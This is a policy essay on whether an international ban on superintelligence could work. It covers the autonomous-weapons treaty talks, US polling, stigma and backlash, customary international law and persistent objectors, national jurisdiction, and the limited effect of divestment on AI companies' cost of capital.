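
Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated, are the current test of a preventive ban on AI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, has worked for a treaty against them since 2013. In 2021 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against mines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied the mine campaign too closely.

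They argue that a mine is a kind of weapon, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one flown by a pilot on the ground, and it causes no characteristic wound. The campaign's main legal argument was that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but better sensors and software might one day enable them to. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the problem seem far off.

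Rosert and Sauer suggest three changes:

- Campaigners should argue that it violates human dignity for a machine to decide to kill someone, which would remain true however accurate the machine became.
- They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, because a ban needs a clear category of weapon to forbid.
- They should press the CCW to decide by majority vote, and not take the talks elsewhere as the mine campaign did. In 2020 only thirty of its members supported a ban, and no influential state was leading the effort.

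Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that a comparison of three campaigns cannot establish which differences matter most. But their main objection applies at least as well to superintelligence, which is a level of ability in software rather than a kind of object. Their second suggestion could also help. A rule requiring proof that people can control more powerful general models before anyone trains them would fit the problem better than a ban on a category nobody can define, though someone would still have to decide what counts as proof.

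Support for rules on autonomous weapons has since grown greatly. Owuamanam counts more than 120 states in favour of a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on the subject by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and by 164 to 6 a year later.

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so any party could block the proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

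Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The United States had also worked to weaken the text. It had earlier proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat (November 2026). Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the news agencies' accounts agree with his on the main points.

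Russia and the United States stayed in the talks, let them continue and bargained over the choice of verbs, so they probably care a little about how they look. But thirteen years of campaigning have not persuaded either country to give up these weapons. The consensus rule can explain why there is no treaty, but not why both countries are still developing them.

Løvold thinks that the states in favour will now have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. If they conclude one without the United States and Russia, it will be the closest test yet of a superintelligence ban signed without the United States or China. Researchers could then check whether the treaty changed what the American and Russian militaries bought.

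### What Americans say about a ban

Polls regularly find that most Americans worry about superintelligence, but support for banning it depends heavily on the question asked. In the most direct recent poll, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that the survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. About 61% of respondents thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

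The same firm, Bryson Gillette, had run a larger poll a year earlier, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute published the results. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked likely voters to choose between policies and described the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
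| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
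| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

In the middle rows, support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no rules to strict ones. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

The wording, which AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives in full, also matters. The ban would cover all "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proved them safe, so it is broader than a ban on superintelligence and could be temporary. The 82% figure comes from a statement that respondents could only agree or disagree with, and people tend to agree with such statements. The statement also doesn't mention any drawbacks of a ban. Someone who agrees could want a treaty, a licensing system or simply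 more careful companies.

Other surveys had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. Far fewer Americans, 30%, think superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

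People's views on the danger also seem easy to change. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, researchers asked people how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, showed them one of several arguments for the risk, and asked again. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and people lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, even when they found the argument fairly compelling. In two later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

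This suggests that many people have no settled opinion, though the rounds may have differed in other ways, and they asked about danger rather than support for a ban. A better test would adapt the experiment that Herzog, Baron and Gibbons ran on the nuclear ban. Researchers would tell a random half of the respondents that China would build superintelligence first, then see how many still wanted a ban.

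Some of that worry is already visible. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and mentioned the objection that China would continue without restrictions, only 55% of respondents were in favour, including 49% of Republicans. Engagious heard from conservative men who feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. A treaty that included China might appeal to these men, but one without it would do nothing to reassure them.

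There is much less evidence from China. In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, the Jamestown Foundation found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 7.5% thought the harms could be greater. These students may be more optimistic than other Chinese people, but many future engineers and officials will come from this group.

### A backlash against the people who build it

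The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks moral disgust could slow AI more than any formal moratorium. He made this argument in a 2023 entry for a contest on when AI would match human abilities. In his view, people treat harmful things as evil to stop them spreading, and once they see an activity as evil, they avoid everyone connected with it.

Miller expects existing AI to set off the backlash. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lose their jobs to it would have the education, savings and free time to organize. Sexual uses such as deepfake pornography would outrage both Christian conservatives and feminists. Criminals or terrorists would use AI to kill people. The disgust would then deprive AI companies of four things they need:

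- *Talent.* Researchers would find that friends, partners and parents were ashamed of them. Miller thinks they would give way easily, because they are used to prestige and could move to well-paid jobs in video games or cybersecurity.
- *Money.* Investors would avoid AI as some now avoid tobacco.
- *Suppliers.* Banks, law firms and landlords would refuse AI companies as customers.
- *Legal permission.* Legislators find it easier to forbid something that voters already regard as wicked.

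He also argues that stigma would make a ban easier to verify. If most people thought that building such a system was evil, colleagues and neighbours would report anyone who tried, so governments would need fewer inspectors. That could help against a secret company project, but much less against a military project whose staff believed they were protecting their country.

The most obvious objection is that people like using AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, for homework, letters and medical questions, whereas few people ever had a personal use for a landmine. It is difficult to shun an industry whose products you use regularly. Tobacco companies did become disreputable while smokers kept buying cigarettes, but that took decades and clear evidence of who was dying from smoking.

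Miller's best example is research on the genetics of behaviour and intelligence, where he says activists drove away students and funding. When he posted the essay online, one reader replied that the field was small and had little money behind it. AI companies have far more to offer the people they hire.

Another objection is that AI could become a party issue, so that one side's disgust makes the other side defend it. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest gap in its survey at 11 points. But in its full results, the gap on prohibition itself is 17 points. Offered a choice between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The ban still had majority support in both parties, but a president who campaigned against it could quickly widen the gap.

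The disgust might also fall on AI in general. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. People worry about electricity bills and noise as well as AI, and a data centre that serves a hospital is as unwelcome as one that trains a frontier model. Nearly all of Miller's triggers likewise involve AI that a superintelligence ban would allow.

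A general backlash against AI could still slow superintelligence, since it would slow all AI development. But it would weaken the promise that developer states could keep useful AI and give up only the dangerous kind. Each company could also easily defend itself by pointing to its medical research and blaming others for AI-generated pornography. Nuclear energy is a discouraging precedent, because public fear helped to close power stations in Germany and elsewhere while the nuclear-armed states kept their weapons.

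Miller was also thinking about the next twenty years. Many supporters of a ban expect superintelligence much sooner, and a backlash would be useless if it came after superintelligence had arrived.

### Whom a foreign treaty could shame

Governments, companies and researchers care about the opinions of different people, so a treaty signed abroad would affect some more than others. Governments are the hardest to influence this way, because American and Chinese leaders answer mainly to people at home.

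Companies are more exposed to stigma, because they sell in many countries and need people to trust their products. Pressure from their own staff may matter most. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the project continued with other companies, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

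A treaty could give employees like these an argument, particularly at Google DeepMind in London. It would have less effect on a Chinese laboratory whose staff and customers mostly live in China.

Individual researchers are probably the easiest to influence through stigma. Many people at American AI companies grew up or studied in countries that might join a ban. Those countries' universities could refuse to hire anyone who had worked on superintelligence, and their academies could withhold prizes. He Jiankui's case shows how quickly a scientific community can turn against one of its members. But he had wanted other scientists' admiration, and he announced his results just before a conference where he was due to speak. Stigma may have less effect on an engineer at a frontier company, who may publish nothing, earn several million dollars a year and spend nearly all day with people who admire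 the work.

Shaming researchers could also make the projects more dangerous. Miller observes that the people who stay in stigmatized fields tend to be disagreeable and unusually indifferent to criticism. If a treaty persuaded the most conscientious tenth of a company's researchers to resign, the company would slow down somewhat, but it would also lose many of the people most likely to object when a test went badly.

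## Whether the ban could become law for states that reject it

Supporters of stigma-based treaties hope that condemnation will eventually become law that binds all states. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty's rule to bind other states if it also becomes customary law. The United States, for example, has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it accepts most of the convention's rules on navigation as custom. Those rules suit a country with a large navy, whereas a superintelligence ban would require it to give up developing superintelligence.

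### How a treaty rule becomes custom

Customary law has two elements. States must generally follow a practice, and they must do so because they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*, or acceptance as law. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, explains both in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. For example, governments nearly always roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but they do it out of courtesy, so customary law doesn't require it.

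The conduct of a treaty's members provides little evidence of customary law. If they refrain from building superintelligence because the treaty forbids it, their restraint shows only that they are complying with the treaty. The Commission therefore gives particular weight to what non-parties do. It also says that the states following a practice should include some that had the opportunity to apply the rule, and states without frontier AI have little opportunity to build a superintelligence.

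No state has ever built a superintelligence, but this uniform practice does not by itself make a ban customary law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice held that abstaining counts towards custom only when states feel a duty to abstain. The United States and China have no superintelligence because nobody yet knows how to make one, not because they feel bound to refrain.

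The International Court of Justice (1969) set out the main test for whether a treaty rule has become custom in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, which puts every point of a boundary equally far from the nearest coasts. West Germany's coast curves inward, so this would have left it with a small share. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 convention that contained the rule, but its neighbours argued that the rule had become custom.

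The judges disagreed. They accepted that very widespread and representative membership of a treaty might be enough, even after a short time, but only if it included the states "whose interests were specially affected". State practice, including that of those states, also had to be extensive and virtually uniform. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite only about fifteen boundaries, and more than half of the states concerned belonged to the convention or soon joined it.

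The judges also doubted that equidistance was the kind of rule that could become general law, because the convention required states to seek an agreement first, made a vague exception for "special circumstances" and let members opt out of the rule. A superintelligence treaty could have a similar problem. A numerical training limit like the one in MIRI's draft looks more like a regulation than a general rule of law. "No state may build superintelligence" is a better candidate, but governments would have to agree on what it meant.

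Even if a customary rule forms, a state can remain exempt as a *persistent objector*. Under the Commission's conclusions, it must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states, and repeat it whenever silence might look like consent. The exemption does not apply to the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the prohibitions of genocide and slavery. A ban on superintelligence could hardly become one of those rules over American and Chinese opposition, because the international community as a whole must accept them.

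### How nuclear-armed states resisted a customary ban

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. States that thought the law never permits it pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The nuclear powers replied that circumstances that might justify using one had fortunately not arisen. According to Trident Ploughshares, a group that campaigns against British nuclear weapons, Britain argued that a customary ban would need clear evidence of support from "the generality of States" (*A 2012 Summary of the United Kingdom's Position*, 2012).

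The International Court of Justice (1996) found no ban on using nuclear weapons in customary law. Governments were "profoundly divided" on whether decades of non-use reflected a legal duty, so the judges could not conclude that states accepted such a duty. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. The judges saw a growing belief that a ban should exist, but too many states still relied on deterrence for it to have become law.

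Two other parts of the opinion would help a developer state. The International Court of Justice said that states need no specific permission to use a weapon, which is unlawful only if a rule prohibits it. The judges also thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but they could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on that part of the answer, which was adopted on the president's casting vote. A government that believed it needed superintelligence to survive would probably cite the passage on survival.

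The majority did not expressly rely on specially affected states or persistent objectors. The Court's American vice-president, Schwebel (1996), came closer in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, writing that possessing nuclear weapons for deterrence was "not a practice of a lone and secondary persistent objector" but that of five major powers with many allies. On this view, opposition on such a scale had stopped a rule from forming at all, so the nuclear states did not need an exemption.

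The United States, Britain and France used both arguments in the 2017 joint statement in which they refused to join the nuclear ban. They said there would be "no change in the legal obligations on our countries", according to London CND's *UK refuses to 'sign, ratify or ever become party to' nuclear ban*. They also rejected any claim that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed to it, as a persistent objector must. They argued in effect that the specially affected states were missing, pointing out that the other nuclear-armed states and almost all states that relied on deterrence had stayed away from the talks. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in October 2018.

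Opposition to the nuclear ban went well beyond the countries with nuclear weapons. Perkovich (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, counts 48 states that voted against holding the negotiations or abstained, most of which relied on an ally's nuclear protection. A superintelligence ban might have fewer open opponents, which would help because the Commission looks for broad acceptance with "no or little objection". But if both main developers opposed the ban, having few other opponents would not make up for their opposition.

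### Who is specially affected by superintelligence?

On a narrow reading, the specially affected states are those developing the technology, because they would have to stop. This fits the 1969 judgment, where the judges said landlocked states would have no interest in joining a convention about the seabed. It also fits the Commission's definition, which covers states "particularly involved in the relevant activity". If the narrow reading is right, a ban that the United States and China reject cannot become customary law.

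The wider reading is based on which states could be harmed. If an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill people everywhere, Kenya and Peru have as much at stake as the United States. Shahabuddeen (1996) made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*. He reasoned that because using them could destroy every state, all states were equally affected, regardless of which ones owned them.

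The Commission gives the wider reading some support. Its definition also includes the states "most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule", and it says the term does not refer to a state's power. Its example is foreign investment, where lawyers must look at the practice of the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. By analogy, countries that would suffer from a disaster should count alongside those that might cause it.

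The narrow reading is better supported on the most important question, whether a rule can form without the developers. Shahabuddeen was dissenting, and the majority did not adopt his argument. The investment example adds the receiving countries but keeps the sending ones. Even if all 193 UN members are specially affected, they include the United States and China, which account for most of the relevant practice. Under the wider reading, other states therefore have a say in forming the rule, but they cannot form it alone.

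Even if a future court disagreed and found that a customary ban had formed, the United States and China could still escape it if they had objected early and often enough. But the ban would bind states that had kept quiet. If the United Arab Emirates had neither joined the treaty nor objected, and an American company moved its most advanced training there, the treaty's members could call the project illegal. A customary ban might therefore help stop development from spreading, even if it did not bind the countries where most of it happens now.

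A developer state could also weaken its own position by making excuses. The Commission, following the Court's 1986 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, says that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within a rule tends to confirm the rule. An American president who said that American AI was controllable, and so outside the ban, would make the ban look more like law, while rejecting the ban outright would make it look less so. A government that hid its project and said nothing would have no objection on record. Stigma could therefore have some legal effect, since embarrassed governments are more likely to make excuses or keep quiet. But a government could avoid the problem by stating its objection in a sentence or two, as the nuclear powers did in 2017.

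Supporters of a ban may do better to rely on existing law. Customary law requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries, and in 2025 the Court applied such a duty to greenhouse gas emissions. Members of a ban could argue that building an uncontrollable system breaches this duty, even if the ban itself never becomes custom. However, courts have developed the duty mainly for environmental damage, and it requires states to take care rather than to stop the activity. The United States could cite its companies' safety tests, and judges would have to decide between experts who disagree about the danger.

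The UN General Assembly could vote by majority to ask the International Court of Justice whether the ban binds states that reject it, without the consent of the United States or China. The opinion would not be binding, and neither country accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so other states would have trouble suing them there. The request could also backfire, because if the judges found no rule against superintelligence, developers would cite the opinion for years.

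### What members could do under their own laws

Members would not have to wait for the ban to become customary law, because international law already lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. Britain's law on cluster munitions, for example, applies to British citizens and companies anywhere in the world. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would oblige each member to prevent development within its "borders and jurisdictions".

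The draft would also deny AI chips to outsiders, but it could oblige only its members to stop supplying them. States are generally free to refuse goods and services to outsiders unless they have promised otherwise, usually in a trade agreement. Many trade agreements have exceptions for national security, though the other party may dispute whether they apply. Members would use the same powers to ban financing.

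Suppose Norway joins the ban, and a Norwegian company operates two data centres, one in Norway and one in Texas through an American subsidiary. An American developer rents space in both to train a model that the treaty forbids.

| Activity | Link to Norway | What Norway could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains its model in Norway | Territory | Stop the work and prosecute those responsible, whatever their nationality |
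| The Norwegian head office designs cooling for the Texas site | Territory and nationality | Forbid the work |
| The subsidiary runs the Texas site | Only through its owner | Order the parent company to end its involvement or sell the subsidiary |
| A Norwegian engineer works in Texas | Nationality | Make her work a crime, but not arrest her in the United States |
| The developer trains its model in Texas with American staff | None | Refuse to provide services |

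The engineer could keep working as long as she stayed in Texas. The United States would be unlikely to extradite her to Norway, because extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries. But she would risk arrest if she visited Norway, and perhaps in any other member state that had agreed to extradite people for this offence. If she became an American citizen and gave up her Norwegian citizenship, Norway would lose its usual basis for punishing her later work in Texas.

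Norway could stop the work on its own soil, but the developer could move it to Texas or rent from another company. The United States might also forbid companies on its territory to obey the Norwegian law, much as the European Union told European companies in 1996 not to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba. The subsidiary would then face conflicting demands from its owner and the American government, and it would probably obey the American government because its buildings are in Texas.

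## Whether a ban by non-developers could change investment

Members of a superintelligence ban could not stop work in Texas, but they could tell their own banks and pension funds not to pay for it, and their hospitals and ministries not to buy the results. A foreign ban could reduce investment in frontier AI in three ways:

- *A higher cost of capital.* This is the return a company must offer to the people who buy its shares or lend to it. If enough of them refuse, it has to offer the rest more, and some projects stop being worthwhile.
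- *Lost customers.* Buyers abroad turn the product down, so the company expects to earn less from developing it.
- *Fear of future regulation.* Investors take the treaty as a sign that their own government may one day stop the work, and they hesitate to pay for buildings and chips that could lose their value.

### Financing bans on weapons makers

The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not mention money, but its members promise never to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it forbids, and campaigners argued that lending to a manufacturer is a form of assistance. Belgium passed the first law against financing producers in 2007, a year before governments adopted the convention, according to the campaign Stop Explosive Investments. By 2009 only Ireland and Luxembourg had done the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009).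 By February 2019 the convention had more than a hundred members, and eleven of them had such laws, according to the convention's *States Parties with specific implementation law for CCM* (2019).

Stop Explosive Investments (2018) counted another 35 states that had said the ban on assistance covers investment. Graf, in *How International Law Regulates the Financing of Cluster Munitions*, agrees with this interpretation but reports that banks, individuals and governments still provide billions of dollars to companies that make the weapons. A superintelligence treaty could avoid this dispute by explicitly covering loans, bonds and shares.

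These laws have not visibly reduced the number of producers. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists seventeen, the same number as a year earlier. They include China, Iran and North Korea, whose arms factories do not depend on financing from Belgian banks.

Campaigners can point to Textron's exit from cluster munitions in 2016. In a filing to the American stock market regulator, *Form 8-K* (2016), the company blamed falling orders and the "current political environment". Most sales had gone to foreign customers, and each of those sales needed approval from the administration and Congress. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia because of civilian deaths in Yemen.

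The filing does not mention investors or the cost of borrowing. Textron's spokesman defended the weapon as "smart" and "reliable" in AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). A company has little reason to admit that campaigners forced it to stop, so shareholders may have had more influence than the filing suggests. But on the available evidence, Textron lost customers, largely because politicians in its own country had turned against the sales. Ending production also risked little, since most of Textron's revenue came from aircraft, helicopters and industrial products.

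Campaigners have tried the same method against nuclear weapons for longer and have kept better records. At their latest count, in July 2023, 109 banks, pension funds and insurers restricted investment in companies that make nuclear weapons, according to *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023) by PAX, a Dutch peace organization. The number was 35 in 2014, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*. Only 55 of the 109 ruled out every kind of financial involvement, according to FDC, a Luxembourg pension fund that is one of them.

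ICAN's *Investors reject nuclear weapons* presents these policies as evidence of stigma, which is a reasonable description of the 109 institutions' views. But PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, finds that 301 institutions had significant dealings with 25 nuclear weapons producers between January 2023 and September 2025, up from 260 in the previous results. They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds, an increase of over $195 billion, and provided just under $300 billion in loans and underwriting. Part of the increase must come from higher share prices for arms companies, but stigma is supposed to lower those prices, so this explanation doesn't make the policies look more effective.

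Some investors have also relaxed their rules since Russia invaded Ukraine. In a survey by the investment bank Jefferies, 34% of fund managers allowed investments in nuclear weaponry and 38% prohibited stakes in its manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost ‘Nuclear Exposure’* (2026).

### What happens when an ethical investor sells

The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain why so many exclusions can have so little effect. When a pension fund sells its shares in a company, it sells them to another investor, and the company neither receives nor loses any money. The sale can affect the company only indirectly. The new owner might vote for better behaviour, but that is unlikely, because the owner who cared has just left. Otherwise the sale has to work through the price:

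1. Ethical investors sell, and the share price falls until somebody else wants to buy.
2. At the lower price, buyers get a higher return for each dollar they put in.
3. The company must now offer that higher return whenever it raises new money.
4. Projects that would have earned slightly more than the old cost of capital no longer pay, so the company drops them.

The size of the effect depends on how far the share price has to fall at the first step. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, the fall depends on the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own the targeted companies, the fraction of the market those companies make up, and how closely their returns follow those of other companies. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, ordinary investors treat them as near substitutes and need only a tiny discount to hold more of the targeted companies and less of the others.

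A textbook model of investors who care only about average return and risk shows how the three quantities combine. The rise in the cost of capital is roughly

**m × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − r²)**

where *m* is the extra return that shares earn over safe assets, *d* is the targeted companies' share of the market, *s* is the share of wealth that refuses to hold them, and *r* is the correlation between their returns and everyone else's. Berk and van Binsbergen put ethical investors at less than 2% of American stock market wealth and the targeted companies at about a quarter of all firms. If *m* is 6% and *r* is 0.93, the formula gives about 0.4 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. Their own estimate is 0.44.

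Meta, which has a division named after superintelligence, is a convenient example. It sold $30 billion of bonds on 30 October 2025, eight days after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared. An extra 0.44 basis points on that sum comes to about $1.3 million a year, or three to four minutes of Meta's revenue. *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, puts the effect at 8 basis points under the most generous estimate of the number of ethical investors. That would be $24 million a year, or about an hour's revenue. These figures are only rough for a bond, because the model is about shares and lenders worry more about default than about correlation.

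The formula also shows how many investors would have to refuse before Meta noticed:

| Share of wealth that refuses | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost on $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 basis points | $1.2 million a year |
| 20% | 5 basis points | $15 million a year |
| 50% | 20 basis points | $61 million a year |
| 80% | 81 basis points | $243 million a year |

Foreigners own a little under a fifth of American shares. Even if all of them, including Chinese investors and Cayman Islands funds, refused to hold AI companies, the effect would be close to the one in the second row of the table. Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would need more than 80% of the market to make a real difference.

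They also tested the prediction on companies that entered or left a large American index of socially responsible firms, and found little effect on share prices. Other researchers disagree. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which firms with worse environmental and social scores had higher expected returns, by 13 basis points a month for a typical difference in score. That is more than 1.5 percentage points a year, which on Meta's bonds would be over $450 million.

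The two findings probably differ because the studies measured different things. Firms with bad scores also differ from firms with good ones in their industry and legal risks, and investors may demand a higher return for those reasons. Following one firm as it enters or leaves an index is a better test of whether selling has an effect. But index changes involve fairly small sums, so this test is weaker evidence of what a mass refusal to invest would do.

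### Why AI companies are harder to avoid

Investors can exclude makers of cluster munitions with little effect on their returns, but those who exclude the largest AI companies give up roughly a third of the main American share index and will do much worse than other investors whenever AI shares rise.

In the model, avoiding AI shares would be almost three times as effective if they moved more independently of the rest of the market than Berk and van Binsbergen's targeted firms do, with *r* at 0.8 instead of 0.93. Other investors would find it harder to treat them as ordinary shares, so they would want a larger discount to hold them. But avoiding the shares would also cost the refusing investors more, for the same reason. With 2% of wealth refusing, the companies' cost of capital would still rise by only about 1.1 basis points.

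Until recently, the biggest AI companies also needed little outside money. Alphabet's business brought in about $165 billion in cash in 2025, and it spent about $91 billion of that on data centres and other capital projects. A company that can fund its own projects can ignore what lenders think of it. But in February 2026 Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for that year, more than all the cash its business had produced in 2025. By late 2026 the large AI companies were borrowing heavily.

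Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their shares, buy more and use the votes. That would be hard at two of the main developers, Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, and Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do. Their other suggestion, to fund worthwhile projects that nobody else would, fits a coalition of middle powers much better. If a government withholds a billion dollars from Alphabet, the money will come from somebody else, but spending that sum on narrow scientific AI might pay for tools that would not otherwise exist.

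### Norway's fund

Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.1 trillion in late 2025, and a long record of excluding companies on ethical grounds. An independent Council on Ethics recommended exclusions, and the central bank, Norges Bank, made the decisions. Norway also led the negotiations on cluster munitions and helped to lead the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. It would therefore seem the government most likely to order its investors to stop investing in superintelligence.

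In 2025 Norway's wealth fund sold its shares in the American bulldozer maker Caterpillar because Israel had used the company's machines in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. The fund's ethics council planned to examine Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet next, because they sell cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. On 4 November, before the council could make a recommendation, Norway's parliament voted by 85 to 17 to pause exclusions. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) describes the pause as the first in the fund's history.

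The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the ethics rules were suspended because they could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies, and it would then no longer be a broad index fund, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025). The fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget. Stoltenberg told parliament that seven companies made up 16% of the fund's shares, in a speech quoted in European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, concluded that if you are a big enough company, you "can do whatever you want".

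Under the temporary rules, the council still looks for companies that break the guidelines, but it only informs the bank, which is to talk to them and vote its shares in them, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Older exclusions remain. The pause on new exclusions may not have been complete, because Norges Bank Investment Management's *Exclusion of companies* dates the fund's exclusion of the Indian company Adani Green Energy for corruption to February 2026.

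On 15 October 2026, a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed permanent ethics rules for Norway's Oil Fund, which NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarizes. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and the ethics council would assess companies without recommending action. The fund could also buy shares in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, had called it a paradox that Norway relied on these weapons but refused to invest in their makers.

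Two other proposals, which matter more for AI, would require the bank to consider whether excluding a company would leave the fund less broad and diversified, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. In the opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), Schjerva (2026) says these proposals would make the technology giants "too big to exclude". He points out that an American threat could work without being carried out, as long as the bank believed it.

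The proposals are not yet law. The government will make its own proposal after a public hearing, and the parties it relies on to pass its budget have attacked the report, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). They were angry mostly about nuclear weapons, so parliament could reject the nuclear weapons part and still protect the technology shares. The temporary rules stay in force until parliament decides.

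Norway was trying to protect its own pensions, and the dispute concerned Gaza, not superintelligence. Norwegians might accept a larger loss to prevent human extinction. But the sale would barely have affected the companies. Shares make up about 70% of the fund, so its stake in the seven companies was worth roughly $235 billion, or about 1% of their total value. By the formula, if investors with 1% of the world's wealth refused to hold the companies' shares, the companies' cost of capital would rise by about a fifth of a basis point. A government considering a financing ban would have to explain to voters why they should take the larger risk for such a small effect on the companies.

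### The case that AI companies are exposed

Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate covers existing shares. A company that sells new shares or bonds cannot build without new money from investors. The AI industry now raises a lot of money this way. In February 2026 Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shares and similar securities. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars privately, and news outlets reported in late 2025 that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

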